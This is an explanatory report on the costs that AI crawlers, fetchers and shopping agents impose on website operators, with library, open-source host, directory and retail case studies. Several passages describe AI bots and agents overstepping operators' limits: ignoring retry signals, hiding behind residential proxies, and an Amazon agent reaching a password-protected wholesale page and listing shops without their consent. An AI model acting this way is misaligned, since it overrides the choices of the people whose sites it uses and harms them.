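# Harm to website owners from excessive AI crawling

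## Bots that read websites, and the three complaints about them

A web bot is a program that requests pages from websites without a person choosing each one. Search engines have used bots since the 1990s to find and index pages. AI companies now run bots too. Some gather text for training models, some look things up when a person asks an assistant such as ChatGPT a question, and some carry out tasks on websites for users. Site operators (the companies, charities and individuals who run websites) pay for the servers that answer all these requests.

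Many operators object to this traffic, for different reasons. Some say that bots send more requests than their servers can handle. Others say that companies use copied articles or listings (such as homes for sale) to compete with the site that compiled them. Some also complain that bots go beyond public pages into data the operator had not opened to them.

### From request to origin server

A program that requests a page, such as a browser or a bot, is called a client. On many sites, the request first reaches a cache, which stores ready-made copies of pages. The site's operator often rents this cache from a content delivery network, a company with machines in many cities. If the cache has a usable copy of the page, it sends that copy to the client. Otherwise the request goes on to the origin server, the operator's own machine, which has to produce the page.

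Sending a stored copy of a page takes very little work, but producing a page can take a great deal. For a search result, the origin server has to query a database, rank the matches and build a page around them, and perhaps nobody will ask for that page again. Martijn Koster warned in *Robots in the Web* (1995) that a search puts a far higher load on a server than retrieving a plain document.

A site can also have a very large number of pages built on demand. A shop with ten on/off filters has 2^10 = 1,024 versions of a single product list, often each with its own address. Twenty filters give more than a million. A site that hosts software may offer a page comparing any two versions of a project, and 1,000 versions make 499,500 pairs. A person looks at a handful of these pages, but a bot that follows every link may request them all. Koster described the extreme case, a script that generates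 an endless series of pages, each linking to another one level further down. Robot writers called these "black holes".

A count of requests is therefore a poor measure of load. If 10,000 people read the same news story within an hour, the origin server may need to build the page only once, and the cache can serve the other readers. If a bot fetches 10,000 different old pages once each, the cache may hold none of them, and the origin server has to build every one. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, that AI crawlers favour rarely read pages, which are missing from its regional caches and have to come from its main data centres.

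A bot that returns to a page can reduce the server's work by sending the date of the copy it already has. If the page has not changed, the server replies with a short code instead of the page. Google's crawling systems support these conditional requests, though not every Google crawler uses them. Chen and colleagues looked for them by asking AI services about pages on servers they controlled and logging the requests. In those logs, the programs that fetch pages for the developer versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models sent no conditional requests and asked for the whole page every time they returned.

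### Four kinds of AI bot

AI companies run bots for several purposes, and the larger companies usually give the bot for each purpose its own name. The bot sends this name with every request, in a label called the user agent string, but any client can send a false name.

A crawler fetches many pages by following links or lists of addresses, and a training crawler does so to collect material for training AI models. Two training crawlers are GPTBot, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and ClaudeBot, from Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

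Search crawlers collect pages for an index that a search engine or an AI assistant uses to answer questions. OpenAI's search crawler is OAI-SearchBot, and its training crawler is GPTBot. Training and search crawlers differ in how their pages are used, which may not be visible in a site's traffic. OpenAI says that if a site allows both of its crawlers, it may crawl the site once and use the results for both purposes.

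A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, requests a page when a person asks an assistant a question that calls for it. Each question leads to only a few requests, so the volume depends on how many people are asking. Such fetches grew more than 15-fold over 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a large content delivery company, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Koster had a similar worry in 1995. He thought that nobody should distribute robots to ordinary users, and he was most troubled by "the sheer number of possible users".

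The newest kind is the AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, such as browsing, filling in forms or querying a database. Google's agent, which appears in server logs as Google-Agent, navigates the web and performs actions at a user's request. Google lists it among its user-triggered fetchers, so the two categories overlap. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the fetchers they tested ran the scripts on a page, whereas *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, describes agents as using real browsers for tasks that people typically do. Such an agent can press buttons and open menus that a plain fetcher doesn't reach, and site operators will find it much harder to tell from a human visitor.

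### robots.txt

The oldest way for a website operator to instruct bots is a text file named robots.txt, which was created because bots were overloading servers. In 1993 and 1994, some bots swamped servers with "rapid-fire requests" or retrieved the same files repeatedly, according to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) says that crawlers also overwhelmed the site of Martijn Koster, who created the standard.

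In *Important*, a message sent to a mailing list for web developers on 25 February 1994, Koster (1994) proposed a remedy that required no change to servers or browsers. He asked readers not to debate whether robots were good or bad, writing that they caused "operational problems" but also provided very useful services. By 30 June, most of the robot developers on a dedicated mailing list had agreed on the text of a standard. A few days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots then in operation already used the standard or would soon.

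A bot that follows the standard fetches the file from a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt, and reads the rules before it requests other pages. A small file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

The first two lines disallow the whole site for GPTBot, since every address on a site begins with a slash. The asterisk stands for every bot the file does not name, and the last line disallows addresses beginning with /search for those bots, because each request there would require a database query. An operator can add an "Allow" line to make an exception, and where two rules conflict, the longer, more specific one applies. Bots may fetch any address that no rule covers.

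For 25 years this remained an informal agreement, and developers interpreted its details differently. Google began an effort to standardise it in 2019. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). The new text specified details such as how long a crawler should rely on an old copy of the file (normally no more than 24 hours). The 1994 text had said that the standard was "not enforced by anybody", and compliance is still voluntary and uneven.

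The standard also has no direct way to say what a bot may do with a page after fetching it. An operator who objects to AI training but not to search has had to find and list the name of each company's training crawler. On 30 October 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to support a common signal against training (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). To use it, the operator writes ordinary rules under the name `__usage_ai-training` instead of a bot's name. An asterisk rule that turns all bots away does not count as this signal, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Anthropic says that it has begun to recognise the signal and is extending this across its services. The other three had not yet implemented it when Sasson wrote on 1 November.

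### Signals to slow down

robots.txt tells a bot where it may go, and the official standard has no rule about speed. Some companies recognise an extra line, Crawl-delay, which usually gives the number of seconds to wait between requests. Anthropic supports it. A delay of one second still permits 86,400 pages a day, and each bot that respects the line counts only its own requests.

A server can also react while requests are coming in. Every reply carries a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page that does not exist. Status 429 means the client has sent too many requests, and 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable. The server can include a Retry-After header with either code, a line that specifies how long to wait before trying again. Sending such a reply takes the server far less work than building a page, but the client is not obliged to wait.

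Chen and colleagues tested this by answering the fetchers with a 503 or a 429 and a ten-second Retry-After. None of the services waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after the 503 and gave up after the 429. Anthropic's gave up both times. xAI's sent several overlapping requests, as it did for ordinary pages, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them was a retry. A client that gives up does the server no harm, so the result is less damning for Anthropic than the statement that no service acts on Retry-After suggests. The test covered only user-triggered fetchers, and the large training crawlers may behave differently.

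These signals can combine in ways operators don't intend. Under the 2022 standard, if a request for robots.txt returns a code between 400 and 499, the crawler may treat the whole site as open. If it returns a server error, 500 or above, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. Read literally, an operator who answers every request from a busy bot with 429, including the one for robots.txt, lifts all the restrictions in the file. Anthropic similarly warns that blocking its bots' network addresses may stop them from reading an operator's opt-out.

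### Pages in exchange for visitors

Website operators accepted the cost of being crawled by search engines because it brought them readers. A search engine copied a site's pages into an index and showed people links to them. Some people followed the links, and they might then buy something, subscribe, donate or look at an advertisement. This exchange was a custom, mostly without signed agreements. Koster noted in 1995 that a company might find the cost of serving potential customers worthwhile, but not the cost of serving robots. He also thought the web community might accept a robot whose data everyone could use, but might not accept one that worked for a single user.

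AI bots fit this custom to different degrees. A training crawler collects pages for training, which need not produce any link to them. A search crawler stays closer to the custom. OpenAI says that sites that block OAI-SearchBot will not be shown in ChatGPT's search answers, though they may still appear as navigational links. But readers have less reason to click when an answer already contains what they wanted, whether the page was found by a search crawler or brought in by a user-triggered fetcher. When an AI agent visits, a shop may make a sale without any person looking at its pages, while a site that depends on advertising earns nothing.

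A common way to compare crawling with referrals is the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's bots fetch from a site for each visitor its products send there. A high ratio can come from heavy crawling or few referrals, which are different problems for a website operator.

### Load, competing reuse and private access

One bot can cause all three complaints, but each can also arise alone. A crawler stuck among endless calendar pages burdens a server even if nobody uses what it collects. A rival can copy a whole catalogue slowly, at night, and add almost nothing to the server's load. An agent may do serious harm with one request if it opens a confidential record.

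| Complaint | What is harmed | What would measure it | An innocent case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Server capacity, the operator's budget, and speed for other visitors | Requests that reach the origin server, the computing time they use, and the resulting bills and outages, for each bot | A rush of human readers after a site appears in the news |
| Competing reuse | Income from the content, and the reason to go on producing it | Copied material in the rival product, and visits or sales compared with similar sites that nobody copied | Two directories that list the same businesses because each collected the facts itself |
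| Access to private data | The confidentiality of the data, and the operator's control over who sees it | Records of what the bot obtained, what barrier stood in the way and whose permission it had | An agent that logs in to a customer's account at that customer's request |

A practice that eases one complaint can make another worse. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other customers' questions. This reduces the load on the website's server, since one request replaces many. But a publisher that charges for each fetch is paid only once, however many answers use the page, and cannot tell how many there were.

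The complaint about private data depends largely on what counts as a barrier. A 2026 workshop report from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the internet's technical design, distinguishes declarative mechanisms, such as robots.txt and terms of service, from active ones, such as paywalls. A gated page, which requires a login, a payment or some other permission, has an active barrier. A page that is only listed in a "Disallow" line in robots.txt has none, so anyone with a browser can open it. Koster, Illyes and colleagues state that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization". They add that listing an address there publicly reveals that it exists, and advise operators who want to control access to use a real security measure such as a password.

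## The case of site operators who carry the cost

Operators who complain about load mostly object to who pays for it. They publish for readers, students, customers or other programmers, and they buy enough server capacity for those people. When a company sends a bot to copy the pages, the company keeps the benefit, while the operator pays for the bandwidth, the computing and the staff who keep the site running. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides to incur it. Because the bot's owner pays only part of the cost of fetching pages, it has little reason to avoid requesting ones the bot already has.

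openDemocracy's *AI bots may lead to the end of the internet* quotes the researcher Audrey Hingle, who writes that those who gain most from large-scale crawling are "largely insulated from the costs it creates". The operators who pay may have little money. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* notes that open-source projects pay unexpected bandwidth bills out of small, stretched budgets.

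Operators are often told to cache more pages, speed up their software or pay a company such as Cloudflare to filter the traffic. DeVault (2025), in *You cannot have our user's data*, replied for SourceHut, a subscription-funded host for open-source software projects. He wrote that some software cannot be served as cheaply as fixed pages, and that staff have limited time to make special arrangements with AI companies. His more basic objection was that the advice assumes these companies are entitled to the data. SourceHut lets bots collect public pages for search engines, archives and open-access research, but not for training models. That objection is about how companies use the pages, so it would stand even if crawling cost SourceHut nothing. The argument about cost needs evidence of the burden, which operators have been publishing since 2024.

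### Crawlers that gave their names

Read the Docs hosts documentation for open-source projects and says it is generally friendly to bots. Its *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) reports that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages from the site in May 2024, including almost 10 terabytes in a single day. The bandwidth cost more than $5,000. A bug made the crawler download the same files repeatedly, in some cases hundreds of times. One file of this kind dated from 2021. The crawler also did not support conditional requests, which would have let it skip files that had not changed.

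Part of the expense came from Read the Docs' own set-up, because an old redirect sent the crawler to an address where the organisation had no cache. But the crawler had identified itself accurately, so Read the Docs could report the crawler's bug to the company behind it, and the company paid the bandwidth bill.

In a second case the next month, somebody used Facebook's content downloader to take 10 terabytes. Staff thought an outsider was probably using the tool, but could not rule out an AI project at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Their email to the contact address in the bot's user agent string bounced, and Facebook never answered.

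Read the Docs then blocked all the bots that Cloudflare identified as AI crawlers. Traffic for downloadable files fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. This is stronger evidence than most operators have, because it compares the same site before and after blocking one class of bot. Read the Docs estimated that this traffic would cost about $1,500 a month if all of it reached the origin servers, far less than one faulty crawler cost it in May.

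Triplegangers is a seven-person company that sells 3D scans and photographs of people to artists and game makers. In January 2025, its chief executive, Oleksandr Tomchuk, found its online shop offline and traced the traffic to OpenAI's crawler, Julie Bort reported in TechCrunch that month. The shop had more than 65,000 product pages, each with at least three photos, and Tomchuk counted 600 network addresses fetching them. He compared the effect to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a site with requests until it stops working. The shop's terms of service forbade bots from taking its images, but its robots.txt file did not disallow OpenAI's crawler. Tomchuk complained that a small company had to know about the file, and about each AI company's bots, before it could refuse them.

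Large companies' crawlers can also keep fetching worthless pages. 404 Media, a technology news outlet, reported an older case in which OpenAI's GPTBot fetched pages from a joke website 3 million times in one day, at up to 150 requests a second. The site's creator, John Levine, had written a short script that generated endless pages of random names, each at its own web address. Few ordinary sites look like this, but Levine's is close to the "black hole" Koster described in 1995.

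### Traffic in disguise

*Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes two waves of crawler traffic at the libraries of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The first, in spring 2024, came from commercial cloud providers, and some of it carried the names of AI crawlers such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Staff brought it under control fairly quickly. The second, late that year, was disguised with an ordinary browser's user agent string and came through home internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast. Identical requests arrived at the same moment from unrelated addresses. The team suspected a residential proxy network, a service that routes its customers' requests through other people's home connections.

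On 2 December 2024, near the end of term, library staff began to report that the online catalogue was denying them access, with a message about heavy load. The university's staff recall in *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) that a busy day normally meant about 100 simultaneous searches, but that the logs now showed 500 or more. Readers can narrow their results with filters, such as language or place of publication. A person might apply half a dozen, but these requests applied 15, 20 or even 25. The library received 11,329 searches combining "Finnish" and "Music" on 4 December, compared with 15 in all of November.

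That day's 648,861 requests came from 22,861 addresses with no clear connection between them, not counting the millions the library had already blocked. At least seven people worked for almost a week to stop the first flood of requests, and the traffic returned several times. The library bought a year's licence for a commercial firewall and later found that the vendor's better bot detection would more than double the price.

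The staff first added server resources and faster software, in line with the advice to add capacity, but the bots used up whatever they added. Colleagues elsewhere who could rent extra servers on demand said this had not solved the problem either, and were worried about the fees.

The searches achieved little even for whoever sent them, because for days they retrieved the same catalogue records by different routes. Casden and colleagues say that libraries would gladly hand over their data in any format to avoid this. They also concede that libraries may have accidentally built "bot traps" by offering so many combinations of filters. Less than two weeks after the worst day, Google wrote that filters of this kind were by far the most common source of the excessive crawling that site owners reported to it.

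Other libraries report similar trouble, though often with less detail. At the University of Delaware, the research repository went from fewer than 10 simultaneous queries to between 80 and 100, and users complained. Duke University Libraries say that bots have sometimes made their sites inaccessible to patrons. In July 2026, the library consortium CLEVNET blamed AI bots for interruptions to its catalogue, relying on its software vendor's analysis (*Important Notice About Aspen Catalog Availability*, 2026). In September, *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026) reported that the American Library Association was hearing of automated searches in library catalogues. In November, *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reported that bots were slowing or crashing academic library sites.

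Crawlers disguised themselves in a similar way at SourceHut in early 2025. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), said that dealing with them took anywhere from a fifth to all of his time in a given week. The site had dozens of brief outages a week, and important work was delayed by weeks or months. The bots requested pages that take a lot of computation to produce, such as the view that shows who last changed each line of a program. They came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly residential. No address made more than one request in any period he tried to measure, so a limit on requests per address would not stop them.

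DeVault had made a similar complaint before AI crawlers arrived. SourceHut had started charging for its automated testing service because people were using it to mine cryptocurrency, and it had threatened to block a Google system that copied entire code repositories all day. Small hosts have been paying for other people's use of their servers for years, and AI crawlers have added to those costs.

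SourceHut proposed higher prices in December 2025. In *Proposed price increases for SourceHut*, DeVault (2025) attributed the increase to inflation since 2018 and plans for investment, and described the business as "still profitable and sustainable". The crawlers had created a great deal of work for SourceHut, but he did not present them as a threat to its finances.

### PatronView and EN World

Nick Gray runs PatronView, a database of American philanthropists with 1.5 million profile pages. His *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (PatronView, August 2026) reports that in one week his server answered 2.5 million requests and sent 1.28 million full pages. His visitor statistics for the same week recorded 5,977 pageviews, or one for every 214 pages sent. The statistics count only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, and Gray says almost no bots run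 it.

The two counts do not separate people from bots exactly. For example, readers who block analytics scripts are not counted. But even if people had viewed ten times as many pages as the analytics recorded, bots would still account for about 95% of the pages served.

The worst day was 22 April, when the site received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, nearly all of them in China. The requests averaged about 42 a second, but each address sent only about ten over the whole day. Gray does not identify who sent them, though he could name some of his other heavy visitors. Amazon's search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day when he blocked it in August. Anthropic's crawler had requested 420,680 pages in one week in June, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and it sent him very few visitors. Crawlers for search-marketing companies, which have nothing to do with AI training,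 had been repeatedly crawling the whole site since the beginning.

PPC Land reports that PatronView's infrastructure bill, normally about $90 a month, rose by roughly 500% during one period of heavy scraping. Most of the bots' requests reach cached copies, so Gray considers the traffic a nuisance, but he thinks it would have threatened the site's existence on a traditional server that charged for computing and bandwidth.

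PatronView is itself built by scraping. Gray collects his data from non-profit organisations' tax filings, annual reports and the donor walls on which museums list their benefactors, and he calls himself "a scraper writing a blog post complaining about scrapers". He says in his defence that he visits his sources a few times a year, not thousands of times a day. Such rare visits put very little load on a server, but an organisation could still object to finding its donor list in somebody else's database.

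EN World, a news site and forum for tabletop roleplaying games, had severe slowdowns in September 2026. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the site's owner, Russ Morrissey, blamed "waves of up to 90,000 AI bots scraping the site for content". Girdwood, who runs another hobby site, says that forums suffer because many simultaneous requests use up the available database connections. Morrissey's statement is good evidence that the site was slow and its staff were struggling, but in it he doesn't name any bots or explain how he arrived at 90,000. If that is a count of network addresses, one program using a residential proxy could account for many of them.

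### Working out who is responsible

An operator's logs show how many requests arrived, when, from which addresses and for which pages, and the bills and staff hours show what they cost. These records don't show what happened to the copied pages. The operator can usually tell which company sent a bot that uses its real name, but has to guess if the bot pretends to be a browser on a home connection, and several operators say so. Grant Slater, a developer at the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, told openDemocracy that "we assume" the scrapers supply AI companies. Jonathan Corbet, an editor of the Linux news site LWN, wrote during its heaviest scraping attack that "there is no way to know who is after the data". He suspected a company that sells scraping through residential proxies, which could have any number of customers.

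Casden and colleagues cite timing as evidence, because the traffic surged after companies released competing generative AI products. They also think that only a well-funded organisation could have adapted so quickly to each defence. But they conclude that they cannot definitively attribute the traffic to particular organisations or purposes.

AI could also have caused such a surge by making scrapers easier to write. Girdwood mentions hobbyists who now build them with automated programming tools. Dohe, who directs digital programmes at the University of Maryland Libraries, describes thousands of new crawlers run by researchers, curious beginners and "after-school script hackers". If this is right, some of the traffic that operators attribute to large AI companies comes from people with no connection to those companies.

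An operator who only wants help stopping the traffic may not need to know who sent it. When the UNC library staff wondered whether their surge in requests counted as an attack, a campus security specialist told them that "authorial intent does not matter", and helped them. The catalogue was unusable whoever was responsible. But an operator who wants AI companies to pay has to show which company sent the requests. Read the Docs recovered its money because the crawler identified itself truthfully. Billing gets harder the more a bot's owner hides, so operators with the worst traffic may also find it hardest to claim payment.

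First-hand accounts are also a poor guide to how common the problem is, because people whose sites run normally have little reason to write about it. The UNC staff asked around their university in spring 2024 and found that no systems in its schools and departments were having problems, while libraries and archives across the country were.

### Harms outside the hosting bill

Bots that pass for people make a site's visitor statistics unreliable. Dohe says AI harvesting makes the statistics virtually useless, and Casden and colleagues expect that a library's statistics from before it found a working defence are massively distorted. Clicky's *Fighting AI bot traffic is basically a full time job now* (2026) describes a web statistics company's six months of work to keep the new bots out of its customers' reports.

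The same confusion can cost a site advertising revenue. Advertising companies check for invalid traffic, meaning visits that do not come from real people, because advertisers do not want to pay for it. An industry speaker quoted by Digiday said that aggressive crawlers were triggering invalid-traffic warnings for publishers who had done nothing wrong. When a major advertising exchange blocks a site over such a warning, the speaker said, the publisher loses a double-digit percentage of the demand for its advertising space. A publisher could suffer this loss even if its servers handle the crawling easily.

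Defending a site also takes people away from other work. At libraries, that work includes essential security work, according to Dohe, at a time when cyberattacks on cultural and educational institutions are rising.

Readers are also affected. UNC's catalogue began to reject off-campus searches with more than 8 to 12 filters, depending on traffic. Very few people search that way, and the library received only one complaint in five months. Gray's readers waited longer for pages to load, because one of his bot defences added a script that took 2,875 milliseconds to load on a mid-range phone, compared with 278 for the site's own scripts. He switched it off in August 2026, and five hours later a scraper took 23,000 pages in an hour.

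Defences against crawlers shut some readers out entirely. DeVault says that SourceHut's defences affected many users because the software could not always distinguish people from bots. In *Abusive AI Web Crawlers*, the web host Mythic Beasts apologises to legitimate visitors caught by its blocks, especially those with very old computers. One server shared by many of its customers was receiving 1.5 million fraudulent requests a day. The finance blog Naked Capitalism described a scraping attack on its own site when it republished Linares's *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026). A reader commented that Cloudflare had been blocking them from the blog without offering a test.

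Operators find such mistakes hard to count. Over 48 hours, Cloudflare issued 106,437 challenges asking visitors to PatronView to prove they were human, and visitors passed 252 of them. Gray takes this as confirmation that nearly all the visitors were bots. He is probably right, but these figures don't distinguish bots from people who gave up and left.

Dohe calls a login requirement the cheapest and most effective defence for libraries, though it contradicts their commitment to public access. Some of UNC's peers already require one for their catalogues. Corbet has considered one for LWN, which depends on subscriptions, but has not adopted it because, he says, bots already create accounts there and every subscriber starts out as an unregistered reader.

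## The case against using copied listings and content to compete

A bot can harm a website without slowing it down, if the bot's owner uses the copied pages to win the site's customers. Directories, marketplaces, shops and publishers all make this complaint.

Publishing a property listing takes work, even though the reader sees only that an office is to let, the rent and the agent's number. The company has to find out that the office is empty, confirm the rent, photograph the building and, later, notice when a tenant moves in.

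CoStar Group, the largest company in American commercial property listings, says in an annual report that its researchers make phone calls, read public records and visit buildings. On these visits they typically take photographs, measure the building, count the parking spaces and find out who the tenants are. The company also surveys property from the air with drones and a low-flying aeroplane. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear a case, CoStar says it has spent almost 40 years and billions of dollars building its commercial property business.

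A rival that copies a directory's finished listings skips nearly all the work of compiling them. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. The rival can charge less because it has lower costs to recover, and the original directory can't match that price and still pay its researchers. If enough customers leave, the directory will check its entries less often or close, and the rival will have no current listings to copy. The argument is therefore mainly about future listings, since few people will pay to build a directory that others can copy as soon as it is finished. Publishers make the same argument about investigations that take reporters months to produce, because a bot can fetch the published story in less than a second.

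### A directory of 50,000 entries

Suppose a company compiles a directory of 50,000 halls that people can hire for weddings and meetings, and a second company copies it.

| | Company that compiles | Company that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Building the catalogue | 20 minutes of staff time per hall at $24 an hour: $400,000 | A programmer's time to write a scraper: $2,000 |
| Keeping it current for a year | Two five-minute checks per hall: $200,000 | A fresh crawl every month: $1,200 |
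| First-year total | $600,000 | $3,200 |

With 2,000 subscribers, the first company needs $100 a year from each to pay for the checks, while the copier needs 60 cents from each of the same number. Both also have to pay for hosting, advertising and customer service, so their prices would differ by less than this, but the copier can still easily undercut the original. If half the subscribers switch, the first company must charge the remaining 1,000 $200 each or check fewer halls.

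The crawl itself would be hard to notice. At one page every two seconds, a bot copies the whole directory in less than 28 hours. The University of North Carolina's library catalogue received about 13 times as many requests on its worst day, and those were for searches rather than plain pages. Spread over a month, the same crawl requests one page every 52 seconds. A faster server or a limit on requests would not help this company.

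The example depends heavily on those 20 minutes per hall. If the halls' owners fill in their own entries and staff spend one minute checking each, the catalogue costs $20,000 to build, and the copier is mostly taking work that the owners did for free. Many real directories get part of their material this way. AI can also lower the cost of compiling a catalogue independently, which reduces what a rival saves by copying one. According to PPC Land, Nick Gray used an AI coding tool to build PatronView, his database of American donors, from public documents.

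### A rival directory: CoStar and CREXi

CoStar owns LoopNet, a website where brokers advertise offices, shops and warehouses. In September 2020, CoStar sued Commercial Real Estate Exchange (CREXi), a competitor founded in 2015, accusing it of filling its site with photographs and other listing information taken from LoopNet. CoStar now says it has found almost 50,000 of its images in CREXi's systems.

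In June 2025 Judge Consuelo Marshall, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, found "ample evidence" that CREXi and its contractors in India had copied listings that appeared only on LoopNet. Staff were told to take screenshots of the photographs to remove CoStar's watermark. These findings come from CoStar Group's *Federal Court Finds Rival CREXi Copied and Cropped Thousands* (2025), a press release that quotes the passages most favourable to the company. It also reports that the judge denied both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial, known as summary judgment.

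People, not AI bots, did the copying in this case by taking screenshots. The case is useful because court proceedings revealed the rival's internal instructions, which a website operator can't see in server logs. A scraper could do the same job for much less money than a team of contractors.

CREXi denies wrongdoing. Latham & Watkins' *Real Estate Co Must Face CoStar Revived Copyright Claims* quotes CREXi's lawyer, Elliot Peters, who called the suit another chapter in CoStar's "predatory, anticompetitive behavior". CREXi has also presented itself as a platform that followed brokers' instructions. Online Marketplaces' *CoStar Wins Copyright Infringement Lawsuit against Competitor CREXi* (2023) reported its argument that many brokers use LoopNet to store their own images. The defense has some merit, because a broker with an empty warehouse wants as many people as possible to see the advertisement.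 A copied listing may therefore help the broker it belongs to while hurting the directory it came from.

CoStar answers that its terms already let brokers advertise elsewhere, since brokers keep the rights to whatever they upload and can give it to anyone. They may not take material directly from CoStar's sites and hand it to a competitor. CoStar Group says on its page about the case that it licenses photographs taken by its own photographers to brokers for their listings, but forbids the use of those photographs on competing marketplaces. The company also says the judge found that CoStar owned all the photographs in dispute. CREXi's reply is therefore much more persuasive for a rent figure or description that a broker supplied than for a picture that CoStar paid someone to take.

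Small directories make the same complaint. Biproxi, another competitor, said that CREXi appeared to have tried to copy its online data "at no cost" instead of seeking a partnership, the usual route. CoStar publicises this unproven accusation on its case page, but the accusation comes from a much smaller company than CoStar.

Neither side had won at trial by March 2026. RISMedia's *Court Report* (2025) says that Marshall refused in October to suspend CoStar's claims indefinitely. The 24 February calendar of the US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) marks the pretrial conference and jury trial as "vacated", which appears to mean that the court had taken them off its schedule. On 23 March the Supreme Court declined to hear CoStar's appeal against the revival of CREXi's claims that CoStar illegally protected a monopoly, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Must Face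 CREXi’s Revived Monopoly Claim as Justices Pass* (2026).

CoStar also sued the housing website Zillow in July 2025 over more than 46,000 photographs in rental listings, according to The Real Deal's *Supreme Court punts on CoStar appeal, clearing path for antitrust fight* (2026).

### Shops that found themselves on Amazon

Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature lets people buy products from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app or site. Amazon shows these products among its ordinary search results, labelled as coming from other brands. When a customer orders one, an AI agent passes the customer's payment and delivery details to the shop's website, and the shop sends the goods.

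Angie Chua, who founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016, had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed orders from a "buyforme.amazon" email address, many for products she had discontinued or run out of. She told Modern Retail (*Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products*, 2026) that Amazon had turned her business into a drop shipper, a supplier that ships goods sold through someone else's shop, "against our will".

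One business owner's video led others to search for their own products. Amanda Stewart found the 4,000-product catalogue of her children's clothing business, Mochi Kids, on Amazon. One of the independent brands she stocks forbids shops from reselling its goods on Amazon, and Stewart had to assure the brand that she had not listed them. Sammy Gorin, an artist who sells paper goods, found that she could use Amazon's Buy for Me to buy a product from the password-protected wholesale section of her site. She worried that customers who saw her wholesale prices would refuse to pay retail prices, and that a shopper might order without paying sales tax, leaving her liable for it.

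Some of the listings were also wrong, and customers who receive the wrong item complain to the shop. One of Chua's vinyl stickers appeared with a photograph of trousers, which she has never sold. Hoodline's *Minneapolis Jewelers Fume as Amazon Lists Their Rings Without Asking* (2026), summarising a report in the Star Tribune, describes a silver ring that Amazon labelled as gold. The maker could not correct the label herself.

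Amazon replied that it was testing the programme to help customers discover brands it did not stock, and that the programme brought businesses new customers and extra sales. It said it had received positive feedback and that any business could opt out by email. Amazon told ConsumerAffairs that it had enrolled some shops on its own initiative (*Small business owner says Amazon listed its products without consent*).

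This is a better reply than CREXi's, because a stationery shop makes its money by selling stationery and uses its catalogue to advertise it. If Amazon copies the catalogue and sends the shop an order at the shop's own price, the shop gains a sale it might not otherwise have made. Stewart received about 16 such orders between November and early January, and fulfilled some before she knew where they came from.

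But the shops had reasons for staying off Amazon. Stewart wanted to avoid resellers, counterfeits and damage to her brand's reputation. Emi Moon, a digital artist whose whole catalogue appeared there, including gift cards, did not want to be associated with Amazon and thought the company should have asked first. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, said that Amazon normally requires brands to apply, receive an invitation or set up their own listings. By copying catalogues instead, Amazon got a wider selection without persuading anyone to join, so this too is partly free-riding, even though the shop keeps the sale.

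Amazon removed Chua's products from the programme when she asked, but incomplete pages remained, with titles and descriptions jumbled together from her original keywords. She feared that these pages would draw searches away from her own site. Another owner's post, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, claimed that shops could neither opt out nor tell which orders came from Amazon. That claim was too strong, since Chua had managed both, but a shop had to discover that Amazon had listed it before it could opt out.

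Amazon has objected when others do something similar to its own store. In November 2025 it sent a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, whose Comet browser lets an AI agent shop on Amazon for a user. It said shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. BusinessCloud reports that Amazon later took legal action. That principle would seem to require Amazon to at least ask shops whether they want to be included in Buy for Me.

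The number of shops that objected is uncertain. Chua's survey had drawn 145 responses from brands by early January, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* later put the number of affected businesses at over 180. These owners came forward after a public appeal. Shops happy with the extra orders had no reason to answer it, and Amazon has not said how many shops it listed.

### An assistant that answers from the source

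An AI assistant can take a directory's customers without publishing one itself. If somebody asks which families have given money to a museum, and the assistant answers from a page on PatronView, that person may have no need to visit the site. Gray worried about this with Amazon's search crawler, which supplies answers to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and its voice assistant, Alexa. He wrote that the crawler would never send him visitors, and he doubted that the answers would even name his site. Claude does send people links, but Gray counted only 12 visitors from Claude in the June week when Anthropic's search crawler was reading his site heavily.

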